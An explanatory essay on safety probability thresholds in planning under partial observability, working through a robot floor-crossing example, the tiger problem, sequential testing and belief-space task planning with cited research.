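# Probability thresholds for safety in planning under partial observability

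## Beliefs, safety predicates and threshold rules

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions when the available sensors do not reveal everything that matters. For example, a robot may have to cross a floor without knowing whether it will bear the weight, and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system has only noisy estimates of where the other aircraft is. The planner therefore works with probabilities, and many designers add a safety threshold. The machine may go ahead if the probability that doing so is safe is at least, say, 95%, and otherwise it must look again or keep away. Such rules are easy to misread because engineers have applied the threshold to several different probabilities, and requiring 95% for one can be much stricter than requiring 95% for another.

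### A patch of floor

For example, a robot reaches a patch of floor that may be unsafe. Crossing the patch scores 10 points if it is safe and −90 if it is unsafe, and going around it scores 0. The robot's initial probability that the patch is safe is 0.85. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patch is safe. Each reading deducts 1 point, and errors are independent across readings.

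The *state* is the set of facts about the world that matter to the decision, here either "safe" or "unsafe". The robot's possible *actions* are to cross, to avoid, and to take a sensor reading. An *observation* is the result of a reading, and it can be wrong. The *reward* is the number of points an action earns in a given state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the robot could be in. The best policy would be trivial if the robot could see the state, but it can't, so the policy has to rely on other information.

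The standard model for problems of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Markov* means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model was developed in operations research, and *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces it to Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it to a wide audience in AI. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and three functions. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, O gives the probability of each observation, and R gives the reward. In the floor patch example, T leaves the state unchanged because looking at the floor does not alter it, and O contains the sensor's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

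The model does not separate actions that sense from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as a strength, because nearly every action does some of both. For example, driving forward changes a robot's position, and if the robot hits a wall, it may also learn that the corridor is a dead end.

### The belief and how it changes

The policy chooses actions based on the *belief* instead of the state. The belief assigns a probability to every possible state, given everything the robot has done and observed. It is a sufficient statistic, so the full history adds no further information about the current state. A single best guess would be inadequate because it omits how uncertain the robot is. The best guess is "safe" whether the probability of being safe is 0.85 or 0.997, but the probability of being unsafe is fifty times larger in the first case.

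Bayes' rule determines how a reading changes the belief. For a yes-or-no question, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.85 is odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.67 to 1. A "safe" reading is four times as likely from a safe patch as from an unsafe one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by four. An "unsafe" reading divides them by four.

| Readings so far | Odds that the patch is safe | Belief that it is safe | Chance of failure if the robot crosses now |
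|---|---|---|---|
| One "unsafe" | 1.42 to 1 | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| None | 5.67 to 1 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| One "safe" | 22.7 to 1 | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| Two "safe" | 90.7 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| Three "safe" | 363 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

One "safe" and one "unsafe" reading cancel in either order and leave the robot's belief at 0.85, because only the difference between the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" readings matters. The robot also can't expect a reading to raise its belief on average. A first reading is "safe" 71% of the time and "unsafe" 29% of the time, and the average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 0.85. The reading moves the belief either above or below 0.85.

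Current systems use the same arithmetic. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, ask a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) whether facts such as "the cabinet is open" hold. They then add the log odds of each answer to the previous log odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. An answer of 0.5 adds zero, so the belief stays unchanged.

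The general rule needs one more step, because most actions change the world as well as reporting on it. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum applies the action to the old belief b, the factor in front weights the result by how likely the observation is in the new state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it west. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. Not seeing the goal after the move is evidence that the robot isn't in the third square, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45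 across the four squares. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost square rises to 0.736.

All of this holds only if T and O are correct. If a shadow on the floor causes the same sensor error three times in a row, three "safe" readings provide little more evidence than one, and the 0.997 in the table is too high.

### The safety predicate and the threshold

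A *safety predicate* is a true-or-false statement about the world that determines whether an action is safe, such as "this patch of floor is safe to cross". Its probability is the total belief in all the states where the statement is true. If there are only two states, one where the patch is safe and one where it isn't, this is the belief in the first state. A robot with a detailed map might have to add up its beliefs in thousands of states where the patch is safe but other things vary.

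The *confidence threshold*, written τ, is the lowest probability of safety at which the planner may act. The *risk limit*, written Δ, is the highest permitted probability of failure. For a single decision, the two express the same rule, with Δ = 1 − τ, so τ = 0.95 permits a failure probability of 0.05.

A threshold rule governs a choice among acting, inspecting and avoiding. The robot may cross only if its belief is at least τ. At a belief of 0.586, which is below τ, the rule forbids crossing but doesn't determine whether another reading is worth a point or whether the robot should go round. Some planners gather more information by default. The planner in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) picks and places objects only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise moves in for a closer view or pushes an obstacle aside.

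Beliefs move in jumps because readings come one at a time, so a small change in the threshold may not change the decision rule. For the floor patch, τ = 0.95 allows crossing once "safe" readings lead by one. With this sensor, τ = 0.96 and τ = 0.98 both require a lead of two, so they give the same rule.

A planner's rewards can also produce a threshold that nobody specified. In the *tiger problem*, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDP policies, an agent stands before two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which is correct 85% of the time. With a single decision left, the policy with the highest expected reward opens a door only if the belief that it is the right one is at least 0.90. With no fixed end to the game, the policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard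 twice more on one side than on the other, which from even odds means a belief of about 0.97. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five. For the floor patch, the rewards make crossing better than avoiding only above a belief of 0.9. A designer who sets τ = 0.99 overrides that calculation, perhaps for good reason.

### Safe, successful, certain

Suppose the robot takes one reading, then crosses if the reading is "safe" and goes round otherwise. When it crosses, its belief that the patch is safe is 0.958. The probability that it crosses unharmed is only 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8), because it often goes round, and the probability that it crosses an unsafe patch is 0.03 (0.15 × 0.2). A requirement of "95% safety" could refer to any of these three probabilities.

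The first figure is the probability that something in the world is safe, while the other two describe what a plan will do. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of risk. The *immediate failure probability* is the chance that a given action, taken at a given belief, results in failure; for crossing after one "safe" reading it is 0.042. The *execution risk* is the chance that a policy, started from a given belief, fails at any point before it ends, which here is 0.03. The execution risk is lower because it also counts the runs in which the robot stays off the patch. A limit of Δ = 0.04 would therefore allow the policy if it applied to the execution risk at the start, but forbid it if it applied at the moment of crossing. The two risks can differ much more over a long mission.

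Moss and colleagues limit the execution risk to at most Δ and seek the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit. This kind of requirement is called a *chance constraint*. They argue that people find it natural to specify, since industries such as aviation already state their requirements as target failure probabilities.

An older example with the same structure comes from *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994). A robot must paint a widget, then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. The widget has a 0.3 chance of being flawed, and at first any flawed widget also has a visible blemish. An inspection misses a blemish one time in ten and never reports one that is absent. Without inspecting, the best plan is to paint the widget and ship it, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Inspecting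 first raises this to 0.97, ignoring the one time in twenty that painting fails. After an "ok" report, the belief that the widget is flawed is 0.041, but the plan as a whole ships a flawed widget with probability only 0.03. Rejecting a flawed widget also counts as a success, so the plan can still have a high chance of success when the widget is flawed. The robot has to inspect before painting, because paint hides blemishes but doesn't remove flaws, so inspecting afterwards gives no new information about the flaw.

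A plan can be safe even when a fact remains uncertain. The system of Azran and colleagues applies the user's threshold to a set of possible situations. The planner collects the most probable situations until their probabilities add up to the threshold, then looks for a single plan that works in all of them. For example, a plan that works whether or not the book is already in the gripper can meet a 95% threshold even if neither possibility is 95% likely.

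A planner can require certainty instead of a probability threshold, acting only when its observations have settled the relevant fact. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) labels each fact as known true, known false or unknown. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), an inconclusive judgment leaves a fact undecided, and the planner must then sense before taking any irreversible action that depends on that fact. The paper's theorem rules out hazardous actions if the observations are sound, no matter how faulty the component that proposes the plans is.

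That proviso matters because the floor-patch sensor is wrong one time in five, so no finite run of "safe" readings brings the belief to exactly 1, and a robot that required certainty from it would never cross. It would have to find a better sensor or treat some level of evidence as sufficient, which is also a threshold. Kaelbling and colleagues object to three-valued facts on related grounds. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock might sensibly try it before looking it up, but a planner that has only "known" and "unknown" cannot represent "fairly sure". The objection seems right to me for a lock, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but it has much less force for a floor that may give way.

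### Where the thresholds came from

The idea of permitting failure up to a stated probability is older than AI planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced it for industrial planning over time under uncertainty. The planner optimises a quantity, such as cost, subject to conditions that random events may upset. Meeting these conditions in every conceivable case can be ruinously expensive or impossible. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) instead allows violations up to specified probability limits, and shows that under certain conditions the problem can then be restated without random elements. For instance, a rule that stock must cover demand with probability 0.95 becomes a rule that stock must be at least the 95th percentile of demand, which is a fixed number.

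Researchers in AI planning took up a similar idea in the 1990s. Until then most had looked for plans that provably reached the goal. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, made a probability threshold part of the planning problem and accepted any plan likely enough to succeed. Goldman and Boddy (1994), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, looked for a plan that reaches its goal with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user supplies ε. Goldman and Boddy agreed that weighing every outcome by its value was right in principle, but doubted that anyone could yet turn a planner's goals into such values without human help. They borrowed their alternative from the engineers of risky systems, who often specify only a bound on failure over some period of use.

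The bound also saves work, since the planner can stop preparing for contingencies once the remaining ones are improbable enough. In Goldman and Boddy's ski trip example, there is a 10% chance of a blizzard, and a road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. A plan that relies on the road to the first resort succeeds with probability 0.909, so the planner can stop there at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.05. Adding a second resort nearby raises the probability of success by less than one percentage point, because the same blizzard is likely to close both roads. If the planner had treated the two roads as independent, it would have estimated the two-resort plan's probability of success at about 0.99. Goldman and Boddy's simpler method makes this independence assumption, and they built their second, more elaborate method to avoid it.

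In both methods, ε limits the chance that the whole plan fails, but it doesn't set how sure the planner must be before it acts. Goldman and Boddy assume that observations are infallible and that the planner knows an action's preconditions are true before carrying it out. They consider this reasonable for a trucking company, which knows whether its truck has arrived, but probably unreasonable for a robot with approximate sensors.

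CIRCA, a control system from the University of Michigan, uses two probability cut-offs in planning. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) describes tests of it on a flight simulator. CIRCA has to guarantee that its protective reactions run on time, and a processor can guarantee only a limited number of them. The planner therefore estimates the probability that the aircraft will ever reach each situation, and drops from the plan those below a first cut-off, P1, such as flying into a tornado. Ideally, every situation above a second cut-off, P2, would have a route to the goal. In the implemented version, P2 is the probability of the least likely situation on the one route the planner found. CIRCA assumes that all features of the situation are visible, so both cut-offs apply to the probability of *getting into* a state, whereas τ applies to the probability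 of already being in one.

The user sets P1 at the start, but the system raises it automatically whenever the scheduler cannot fit everything in, so how much danger the plan leaves out depends partly on how busy the processor is. CIRCA monitors for the situations it has dropped and makes a new plan if one occurs. But it drops situations based only on their probability, not on how bad they would be or how little time they would leave. Atkins and colleagues mentioned that a later version might take closeness to failure into account.

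## Choosing between acting, inspecting and avoiding

A cut-off based only on probability, like those in CIRCA, is the same for a scratched wing as for a crash. A designer who can assign values to the outcomes can instead derive the threshold from the gain from success and the loss from failure. The derivation takes one line if the robot must decide at once. If the robot can first take a reading, at some penalty, it needs one threshold above which it crosses and another below which it gives up, and both depend on the sensor.

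### The break-even threshold

Let p be the belief that the patch is safe. Let G be the gain from crossing a safe patch and L the loss from crossing an unsafe one, both measured against avoiding. Crossing then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, and avoiding has a value of 0. Crossing is at least as good as avoiding when

p ≥ L / (L + G).

For the floor patch, G is 10 and L is 90, so the break-even threshold is 0.9. At the initial belief of 0.85, crossing has an expected value of 8.5 − 13.5 = −5, so a robot without a sensor should go round.

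The threshold depends on the value of avoiding, because the gain and loss from crossing are measured against it. Suppose the way round is long and taking it loses 5 points. Crossing a safe patch is now 15 points better than avoiding it, and crossing an unsafe one is 85 points worse. The threshold drops to 0.85 because avoiding is less attractive, although the floor is no safer than before.

By the same formula, setting a threshold τ for a single decision implies that a failure is τ/(1 − τ) times as bad as a success is good. That ratio is 19 for τ = 0.95, 99 for τ = 0.99 and 999 for τ = 0.999. People who find it hard to choose between thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999 may find it easier to say which ratio is closer to the truth.

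### What one reading is worth

Now allow the robot a single reading, at a price of 1 point. The natural plan is to cross after a "safe" reading and go round after an "unsafe" one. If the patch is safe, the robot crosses with probability 0.8 and gains 10. If it is unsafe, the robot crosses with probability 0.2 and loses 90. The plan is therefore worth

0.8p × 10 − 0.2(1 − p) × 90 − 1 = 26p − 19.

The reading plan is better than avoiding the patch when p is above 19/26 (0.731), and better than crossing immediately, which is worth 100p − 90, when p is below 71/74 (0.959). The robot should therefore take the reading when p is between these thresholds, avoid the patch when p is lower, and cross without a reading when p is higher. At p = 0.85 the reading plan is worth 3.10 points.

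For other sensors, let s be the probability of a "safe" reading from a safe patch, f the probability of one from an unsafe patch, and c the price of a reading. The two thresholds are then

- avoid below (fL + c) / (sG + fL);
- cross without a reading above ((1 − f)L − c) / ((1 − s)G + (1 − f)L).

The break-even belief of 0.9 lies inside the inspection zone. A robot with a belief of 0.92 would gain on average by crossing, but it gains more by inspecting first, because the penalty for one reading is small compared with a 90-point loss.

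The *value of information* is the expected gain from observing before deciding, compared with deciding now. At a belief of 0.85, the reading is worth 4.1 points before subtracting any points deducted for taking it. At 0.5, where the robot is most uncertain, the reading is worth nothing, because even a "safe" result would raise the belief only to 0.8 and the robot would still go round. The value peaks at 5.4 points at the break-even belief of 0.9, so if taking the reading deducts more than 5.4 points, the robot should not take it at any belief.

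No inspection can be worth more than one with a perfect sensor. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the expected value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a planner should spend on a survey. At 0.85, a robot that learned the truth would cross 85% of the time and gain 10 each time, so perfect information is worth 8.5 points. A free reading can't have negative value for a planner that maximises expected reward, because the planner can ignore it. With a risk limit, information can appear to do harm, as a later section explains.

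Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result. The thresholds depend on the benefits and risks of the treatment and on the reliability and risks of the test. For an invasive test, the risks may matter more than the price.

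This calculation assumes that a test has only two results, with fixed error rates. Many tests return a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off for a positive result. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cut-off changes with the probability of disease before the test. A doctor who uses one cut-off for all patients undervalues the test and orders it too rarely. The argument seems to apply to a robot whose camera software returns a score. If the engineers reduce the score to "safe" or "unsafe" before planning starts, the calculated inspection zone will tend to be too narrow.

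### Reading until the evidence suffices

The robot can usually take more than one reading. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this repeated version of the problem in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), which describes a plan for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides in advance what risk of each wrong decision is acceptable.

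Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* tracks the likelihood ratio, which for the floor patch is the probability of the readings so far if the patch is safe, divided by their probability if it is unsafe. Each reading multiplies or divides this ratio by four, as it does the odds. The investigator sets a lower boundary A and an upper boundary B. The robot crosses when the ratio reaches B, goes around the patch when it falls to A, and otherwise takes another reading.

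The odds that the patch is safe are the initial odds times the likelihood ratio, so for a given initial belief, a threshold on the belief is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. With τ = 0.95 and an initial belief of 0.85, the ratio has to reach 3.35, and one "safe" reading is enough. From even odds, it has to reach 19, which takes three more "safe" readings than "unsafe" ones. A fixed τ therefore requires more evidence when the initial belief is lower.

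The boundaries also limit the probabilities of error. Let α be the probability of crossing if the patch is unsafe, and β the probability of going round if it is safe. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the bounds Bα ≤ 1 − β and β ≤ A(1 − α), which become equalities if the ratio always lands exactly on a boundary. The ratio for the floor patch does so because it moves in factors of four. For example, with B = 16 and A = 1/4, α is 1/21 and β is 5/21.

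With these boundaries, the robot crosses once "safe" readings outnumber "unsafe" ones by two, and gives up once "unsafe" readings outnumber "safe" ones by one. The table compares this rule with three others. "Completed" means that the robot crosses unharmed. A run in which it goes round counts as neither completed nor failed.

| Lead of "safe" readings needed to cross | Lead of "unsafe" readings at which the robot gives up | Belief when crossing | Completed | Failed | Mean readings | Net value |
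|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.958 | 68.0% | 3.0% | 1 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.989 | 64.8% | 0.71% | 2.04 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.997 | 64.0% | 0.18% | 3.09 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.989 | 80.0% | 0.88% | 2.94 | 4.26 |

In the top three rows only the crossing threshold changes. Raising the required lead from one to two cuts failures by 2.29 percentage points and completed crossings by 3.24, so the robot loses about 1.4 completed crossings for each failure it avoids. The ratio is the same when the lead goes from two to three, because every run in which the stricter rule prevents a crossing ends with a belief of 0.586 that the patch is safe, which is odds of 1.42 to 1.

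That is worthwhile when a failure loses 90 points and a completed crossing earns 10. A lead of three still scores worse than a lead of two, because it takes 1.05 more readings on average and prevents only half a failure more per hundred runs. Among these three rules, the lead of three would score best if each reading deducted less than 0.39 points, and the lead of one would score best if each reading deducted more than 1.67.

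### When to give up

At 0.586, the robot should keep inspecting if it can take more readings, because continuing is worth about 1.35 points, compared with 0 for going round. It has a 55% chance of a "safe" reading, which would return the probability to 0.85, where inspecting is clearly worthwhile. An "unsafe" reading would lower the probability to 0.26, and the robot should then go round. The 0.731 threshold from the analysis of a single reading does not apply here, because that analysis assumed that no further reading would follow.

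In the last row of the table, a robot that waits for "unsafe" readings to lead by two before giving up completes 80.0% of its runs instead of 64.8%, while its failure rate rises only from 0.71% to 0.88%. Changing the give-up rule affects completion far more than any of the changes to the crossing threshold. If a robot seems too cautious, its designers might check when it gives up before they lower τ.

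No other rule scores higher than 4.26 with this sensor and these rewards. Once "safe" readings lead by two, the belief is 0.989, and even perfect information would add only 0.98 points, less than the penalty for a reading. When "unsafe" readings lead by two, the penalty for another reading also exceeds its expected benefit. With unlimited readings, the inspection zone runs from 0.388 to 0.974, which is much wider than the zone for a single reading.

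If a designer sets τ = 0.99, the robot must wait until "safe" readings lead by three before it acts. If it still gives up when "unsafe" readings lead by two, failures fall to 0.22% and completion hardly changes, at 79.8%. However, the robot takes 4.30 readings on average, and the net value drops to 3.48. The stricter rule is better only if the penalty for a failure exceeds about 208 points, whereas solving the break-even formula for that penalty at τ = 0.99 gives 990. When the penalty per reading is small, a high threshold is thus justified at a much lower failure penalty than the formula implies. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a designer weighs failure when the robot can inspect.

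The sequential rule also needs fewer readings on average than a rule that takes a fixed number. A robot that always takes five readings and follows the majority completes 80.1% of its runs and fails in 0.87%, almost exactly the figures in the last row of the table, but the sequential rule takes only 2.94 readings on average. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that a sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, among all tests with error probabilities no larger than its own. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the saving over a fixed sample is 50% or more in many cases.

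The theorem applies to a choice between two exact hypotheses, but real floors can have any strength. On a borderline patch, where the sensor is equally likely to return "safe" or "unsafe", the rule in the last row would take four readings on average. In some intermediate cases, the sequential test can need more observations than the fixed sample.

### When a fixed threshold is optimal

Wald's test starts from permitted error rates, whereas Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started from costs, as the floor-patch example does. At each stage the decision-maker either stops and acts or continues sampling at a cost. They gave explicit solutions for the case with two actions, random sampling and a cost proportional to the number of observations.

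In that setting, fixed belief thresholds are optimal. The patch doesn't change while the robot inspects it, every reading carries the same penalty and error rate, errors are independent, there is no deadline, and crossing or avoiding the patch ends the problem. Two robots with the same belief therefore face the same decision problem, however many readings each has taken, so they should do the same thing.

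The beliefs at which crossing is best form a single interval ending at 1. Suppose crossing is best at both 0.98 and 1, and a robot's belief is 0.99. If someone offered to tell it, for free, whether its belief should be 0.98 or 1, each being equally likely, the offer couldn't make it worse off. But the robot would cross whichever answer it got, so crossing now is just as good. By the same reasoning, the beliefs at which avoiding is best form a single interval starting at 0.

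When there is a deadline, the thresholds depend on how many readings the robot has left. With none left, it should cross if its belief is above 0.9. With one left, crossing immediately is best only above 0.959, and with unlimited readings, only above 0.974. The lower threshold changes even more. At a belief of 0.586, the robot should go round if it has one reading left, but with two left, inspecting is worth 0.71 points. A fixed pair of thresholds is therefore a good approximation only when the deadline is distant.

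Inspection may also be dangerous. Suppose the robot has to put some weight on the floor to take a reading, and an unsafe patch gives way under that weight 5% of the time. The zone for a single reading narrows only slightly, from 0.731–0.959 to 0.764–0.957, but a threshold that applies only to crossing doesn't cover the risk of falling during inspection. Starting from 0.85, the robot that reads once and then crosses or goes round now fails with probability 0.036 instead of 0.03, and the increase comes mostly from falls during the inspection.

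Taking a reading can also have side effects that matter to the rest of the plan. Draper and colleagues describe a camera that detects blemishes perfectly, but taking the flash picture requires a charged battery, drains it, and lights up the room. Whether the picture is worth taking depends on what else the plan needs the battery for and whether light would spoil a later step, so a planner can't decide from a belief about blemishes alone.

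A reading may also help with more than one decision. Suppose a fleet is about to cross five patches at the same time, and either all of them are safe or none is. One reading still subtracts 1 point, but it now informs five crossings, so the zone for a single reading widens to 0.70–0.970. At a belief of 0.96, the fleet should take a reading first, although a lone robot should cross without one. A fleet that used thresholds calculated for one robot would inspect too little.

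### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is a small POMDP that illustrates many of these points, and researchers often use it to test planning methods. The agent can't leave, so its only alternative to opening a door is to listen, which loses 1 point. Opening the right door scores 10 points, 11 more than listening, and opening the tiger's door scores −100, 99 less than listening. The break-even formula gives a threshold of 99/110 = 0.9, which matches the floor patch example only by coincidence.

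After a door opens, the tiger moves to a random door and the game begins again. In endless play, the best policy is to wait until one side leads by two. The agent can follow this policy without calculating a belief, using only a counter that goes up for one side and down for the other. A counter is also enough for the floor-patch rules.

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) found that when the penalty for opening the tiger's door was reduced, the best policy listened only once, and when it was reduced further, not at all. Never listening would make no sense in a single game, because even with no penalty, one listen raises the chance of winning 10 points from 50% to 85% and takes away only 1 point. In a repeated game, listening also takes up a turn that the agent could have used to open a door. Measured by average reward per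 turn, guessing is best if the penalty is below about 3 points, and listening once is best from there to about 28. At 100, it is best to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other. A robot deciding whether to inspect therefore also has to consider what else it could do with the time.

The best action also depends on how many turns are left. The 0.9 threshold applies on the last turn, but with two turns left the agent never does better by opening a door first. Opening a door resets the game, so on the last turn the agent would have no information about the doors and could do no better than listen. It can get at least the same total by listening first and then opening a door. *Convex Is Back* (2025) notes that the best policy generally depends on how many times the agent plays. The policy reduces to a simple belief threshold in two special cases,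 when the agent plays once and when it plays forever.

A planner can simplify the problem by choosing each action as if the state will become fully visible one step later. This is quick to compute, but Cassandra and colleagues point out that the resulting policies never act to gain information. A robot at the floor patch would rate taking a reading no higher than standing still, because it assumes it will know the state at the next step anyway. It might therefore stand still indefinitely if doing so carried no penalty.

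A planner can also fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) applies this restriction to a version of the tiger problem in which opening the tiger's door loses 10 points. The best fixed sequence is to listen at every step and never open a door. The plan can't respond to what the agent hears, so the agent listens only because opening a door is worse on average.

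In many planners, the threshold is implicit. POMCP, for example, chooses actions by simulating many possible futures, and a threshold can only be inferred from its behaviour. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) infers it by fitting a rule to the planner's decisions. An engineer writes the form of the rule, such as "open this door if the belief is at least x", and the method finds x. For the tiger problem, the engineer also required x to be above 0.9 and the same for both doors. Decisions that break the fitted rule may need review.

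Language models can get the threshold badly wrong. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play the tiger problem. Given only the latest sound, it opened a door on its first turn in all 40 games and avoided the tiger in 32. Opening a door at a belief of 0.85 has an expected reward of −6.5. Asking the model to keep a written summary of its beliefs changed nothing. When a separate program calculated the exact belief and showed it to the model, without telling it when to open a door, the model listened an average of 1.45 times per game and avoided the tiger in 38 of 40 games. Waiting until one side led by two sounds would avoid the tiger 97% of the time.

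The experiment suggests that this model was better at using a probability than at working one out, but the evidence is weak. The mean score with the exact belief was 3.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.41 to 8.24. That interval includes zero, although Chattopadhayay and Halder state that it doesn't. When they ran the same set-up on 25 games for a different comparison, the success rate was 84% and the mean score was −9.23.

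## Thresholds on symbolic facts about places and objects

The floor patch and the tiger problem each depend on a single uncertain fact. A household robot that has to put a book on a shelf depends on many, such as whether the path is clear and whether the book is already in its gripper. Task planners represent these facts as *symbolic* statements that are either true or false. They describe an action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects*, the facts it changes, and they search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Classical planners assume the robot knows which facts are true. If it doesn't, a designer can set a threshold on the probability of each fact or of the whole combination, and the two rules can permit very different levels of risk.

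### Beliefs as preconditions

*Integrated task and motion planning in belief space* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2013) defines conditions on the robot's belief instead of on the world. In its notation, BIn(cup, cupboard, 0.05) means that the cup is in the cupboard with probability greater than 0.95. The robot can't see whether the cup is in the cupboard, but it can always check whether its belief meets this condition. A symbolic planner can therefore treat the condition like any other fact. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez trace the idea that actions have knowledge preconditions to McCarthy and Hayes in 1969.

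Such a planner treats looking as an ordinary action that changes a belief, and inserts it wherever a later action needs more confidence than the robot has. The planner of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez works backwards from the goal, finding what must hold before each action. For the floor patch with τ = 0.95, one look is enough if the belief beforehand is at least 0.826, and two looks are enough if it is at least 0.543. At a belief of 0.85, the plan is to look once and then cross. If the reading is "unsafe", the belief falls to 0.586 and the new plan is to look twice and then cross.

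That plan assumes the readings will come out "safe". A tree that covers every possible reading quickly becomes too large, so Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez plan with a simplified model in which each action has one outcome. The robot monitors what happens and replans when the outcome differs. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a PR2, a research robot with arms and a wheeled base. The robot knew the objects' shapes in advance, and the method assumed that it never mistook one object for another. A threshold of 0.95 on the cup's location therefore covered errors in position, but not the chance that it was a different cup.

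The choice of assumed outcome also affects when the robot gives up on crossing. After two "unsafe" readings, the robot's belief that the floor patch is safe is 0.26. A crude planner that assumed every look would return "safe" would plan three looks and a crossing, and would value that plan at 7 points. But the chance of three "safe" readings in a row is only 14%, and the best policy is to go round.

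Assuming the most likely reading instead causes the opposite error. When the belief is below 0.5, the most likely reading is "unsafe", so the planner would never predict that inspecting helps, although inspecting is worthwhile down to a belief of 0.388. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in object search. If a set of keys could be in any of ten drawers, opening any one drawer will most likely reveal nothing, so a planner that assumes this result never predicts finding the keys. The paper's planner instead predicts what the robot would see if the most likely state were true. It can then plan to open the most likely drawer and predict finding the keys there, even if that drawer has only a 12% chance of containing them.

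Replanning works well when a mistake can be undone, as when a robot misses a cup, but not when the robot knocks the cup off the table. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos et al., 2024) addresses this problem with a planner called TAMPURA. The planner accounts for uncertainty about the initial state and the outcomes of actions, both when it chooses the steps of a task and when it chooses the continuous movements that carry them out. It can plan to gather information or to avoid irreversible outcomes. Curtis and colleagues report that on several robotics problems it outperformed planners that assume one outcome per action, as well as direct search and reinforcement learning.

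A belief precondition alone can't distinguish recoverable errors from irreversible ones. With τ = 0.95, an action passes the check at a belief of either 0.96 or 0.999, although the chance of failure is forty times as large at 0.96. A planner that uses only this check doesn't rank the safer action higher.

### Many facts at once

Suppose a plan relies on ten facts, each with a probability of 0.95, so each meets a threshold of τ = 0.95. If the facts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The plan passes every check, but there is about a 40% chance that it relies on something false. With fourteen such facts, it is more likely than not that at least one is false.

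For a 95% chance that all ten facts hold, each needs a probability of about 0.995. With the floor-patch sensor and an initial belief of 0.85, one "safe" reading is enough to pass a threshold of 0.95, but passing 0.995 takes three more "safe" readings than "unsafe" ones. The robot would need that margin for each of the ten facts.

The figure of 0.60 assumes that errors in the ten beliefs are independent. The probability that all the facts hold rises to 0.95 if the beliefs are always wrong together, perhaps because they all depend on the same map, and falls to 0.50 if no two are ever wrong together. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can still get an upper bound on the risk by adding up the failure probabilities. If each of ten facts holds with probability 0.995, the chance that any of them is false is at most 10 × 0.005, or 0.05.

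A threshold on each fact is still useful because the robot can check it just before the action that needs the fact, and a failed check shows what the robot needs to look at. But the threshold has to become stricter as the plan relies on more facts, and a designer who sets τ in advance may not know how many facts the plan will use.

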